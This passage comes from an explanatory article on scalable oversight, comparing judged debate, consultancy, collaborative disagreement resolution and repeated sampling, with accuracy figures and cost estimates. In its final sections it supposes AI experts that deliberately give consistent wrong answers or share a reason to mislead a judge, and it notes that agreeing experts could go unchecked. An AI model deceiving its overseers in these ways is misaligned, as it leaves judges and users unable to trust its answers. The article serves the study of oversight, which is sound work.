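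To test whether more computation could have done the same job as the critic, Elasky and colleagues tried two independent consultants who each solved the problem and defended their own solution. By the same count, this needs six calls to the experts, as many as a full debate. Unlike in double consultancy as described above, the consultants didn't have to defend opposite answers. In one pairing the score rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance (p = 0.24). In another it fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003). On the programming problems, then, adding more advocacy did not replace having someone check the work. Elasky and colleagues did not run this control on the visual puzzles.

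Automatic scoring also depends on an accurate answer key. In earlier debates on a different set of programming tasks, the judge approved 90% of the wrong solutions, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to ambiguous specifications and faulty tests. When they had models review the set, they found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. A judge can be penalised for approving a good solution that a broken test rejects, and more debates on the same tasks wouldn't reveal the error.

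### Experts who may change their minds

A debater can't concede, even after realising that the opponent is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the experts concede. Two different models answer a question, and if they disagree, they look for the specific point their disagreement depends on. After each turn, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the discussion and answers.

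Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult academic questions that exactly one of the two experts initially got right. The averages cover three sets of questions, two pairs of experts and two weak judges.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger expert's first answer | 64.6% |

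After a debate, the judges did no better than the 50% they would get by choosing at random, since exactly one expert is right. Disagreement resolution did better, but not as well as always trusting the stronger expert, which takes no discussion. Users might not know which expert is stronger, however. When Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each expert was right about half the time, disagreement resolution averaged 59% and debate 42% (calculated from their twelve comparisons). Always trusting the same expert would then give about 50%, so disagreement resolution did add something.

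The judge had little influence on this result. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the experts reached agreement in 607 of 619 cases, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. If a person judged only the 12 unresolved cases, human effort would fall by 98% and measured accuracy would barely change. But nobody would check the experts when they agreed on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and assume that the experts reason honestly. They also found that the advantage over debate reversed with stronger judges, which did about 3 to 4 points better with debate.

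The choice of judge greatly affects the budget. At the prices they list, a five-round debate between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 costs at most 10 cents to write, since it has ten speeches of at most 800 tokens each, including private reasoning. GPT-4o-mini can read the 1,500 words of argument for about three hundredths of a cent. A person paid $35 an hour would need six minutes to read them, which costs $3.50. Shorter speeches therefore save mostly on the experts' computation when the judge is a model, and mostly on the judge's pay when the judge is a person. With a human judge, an additional draft that makes an argument easier to follow could be well worth its cost.

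Disagreement resolution can save on both, because it stops early when the experts agree. One of the two pairs, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, often agreed within two turns. But each turn includes some extra reasoning about the source of the disagreement, so token use may not fall in proportion to the number of turns.

### Repeated sampling and untrusted experts

None of these studies compares judged debate with repeated sampling from one model at an equal number of tokens. The equal-budget comparisons described earlier involve cooperating models and mostly favour sampling. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar 2023 result by Huang and colleagues, in which multi-agent debate did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

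Voting works well there because every copy of the model is trying to answer correctly and some of its errors are random. A model that is right 80% of the time on every question would reach 98% by taking the majority of nine independent answers. But suppose it deliberately gives the same wrong answer on a fifth of the questions and is always right on the rest. All nine answers then agree every time, so accuracy stays at 80% and the wrong answers look more reliable.

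Cooperative debate has the same weakness if all the agents share the same reason to mislead. Judged debate is meant to change that incentive by rewarding one copy of the model for exposing what another is hiding. The judge has to tell which copy is misleading, which is harder than counting votes and isn't measured in cooperative studies. Debate could therefore do worse than sampling at every token budget when the models are honest and still be worth using when they are dishonest.

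An equal-token test of that possibility would need some experts instructed to deceive. Elasky and colleagues' full debate uses seven calls, which could instead go to one solution, five independent critics and a judge. If every critic is honest, five opinions should be at least as useful as one opinion and a series of rebuttals. But if some of them are lying, the judge can't rely on the majority, and a rebuttal that shows which critic is wrong might then justify the tokens it uses.
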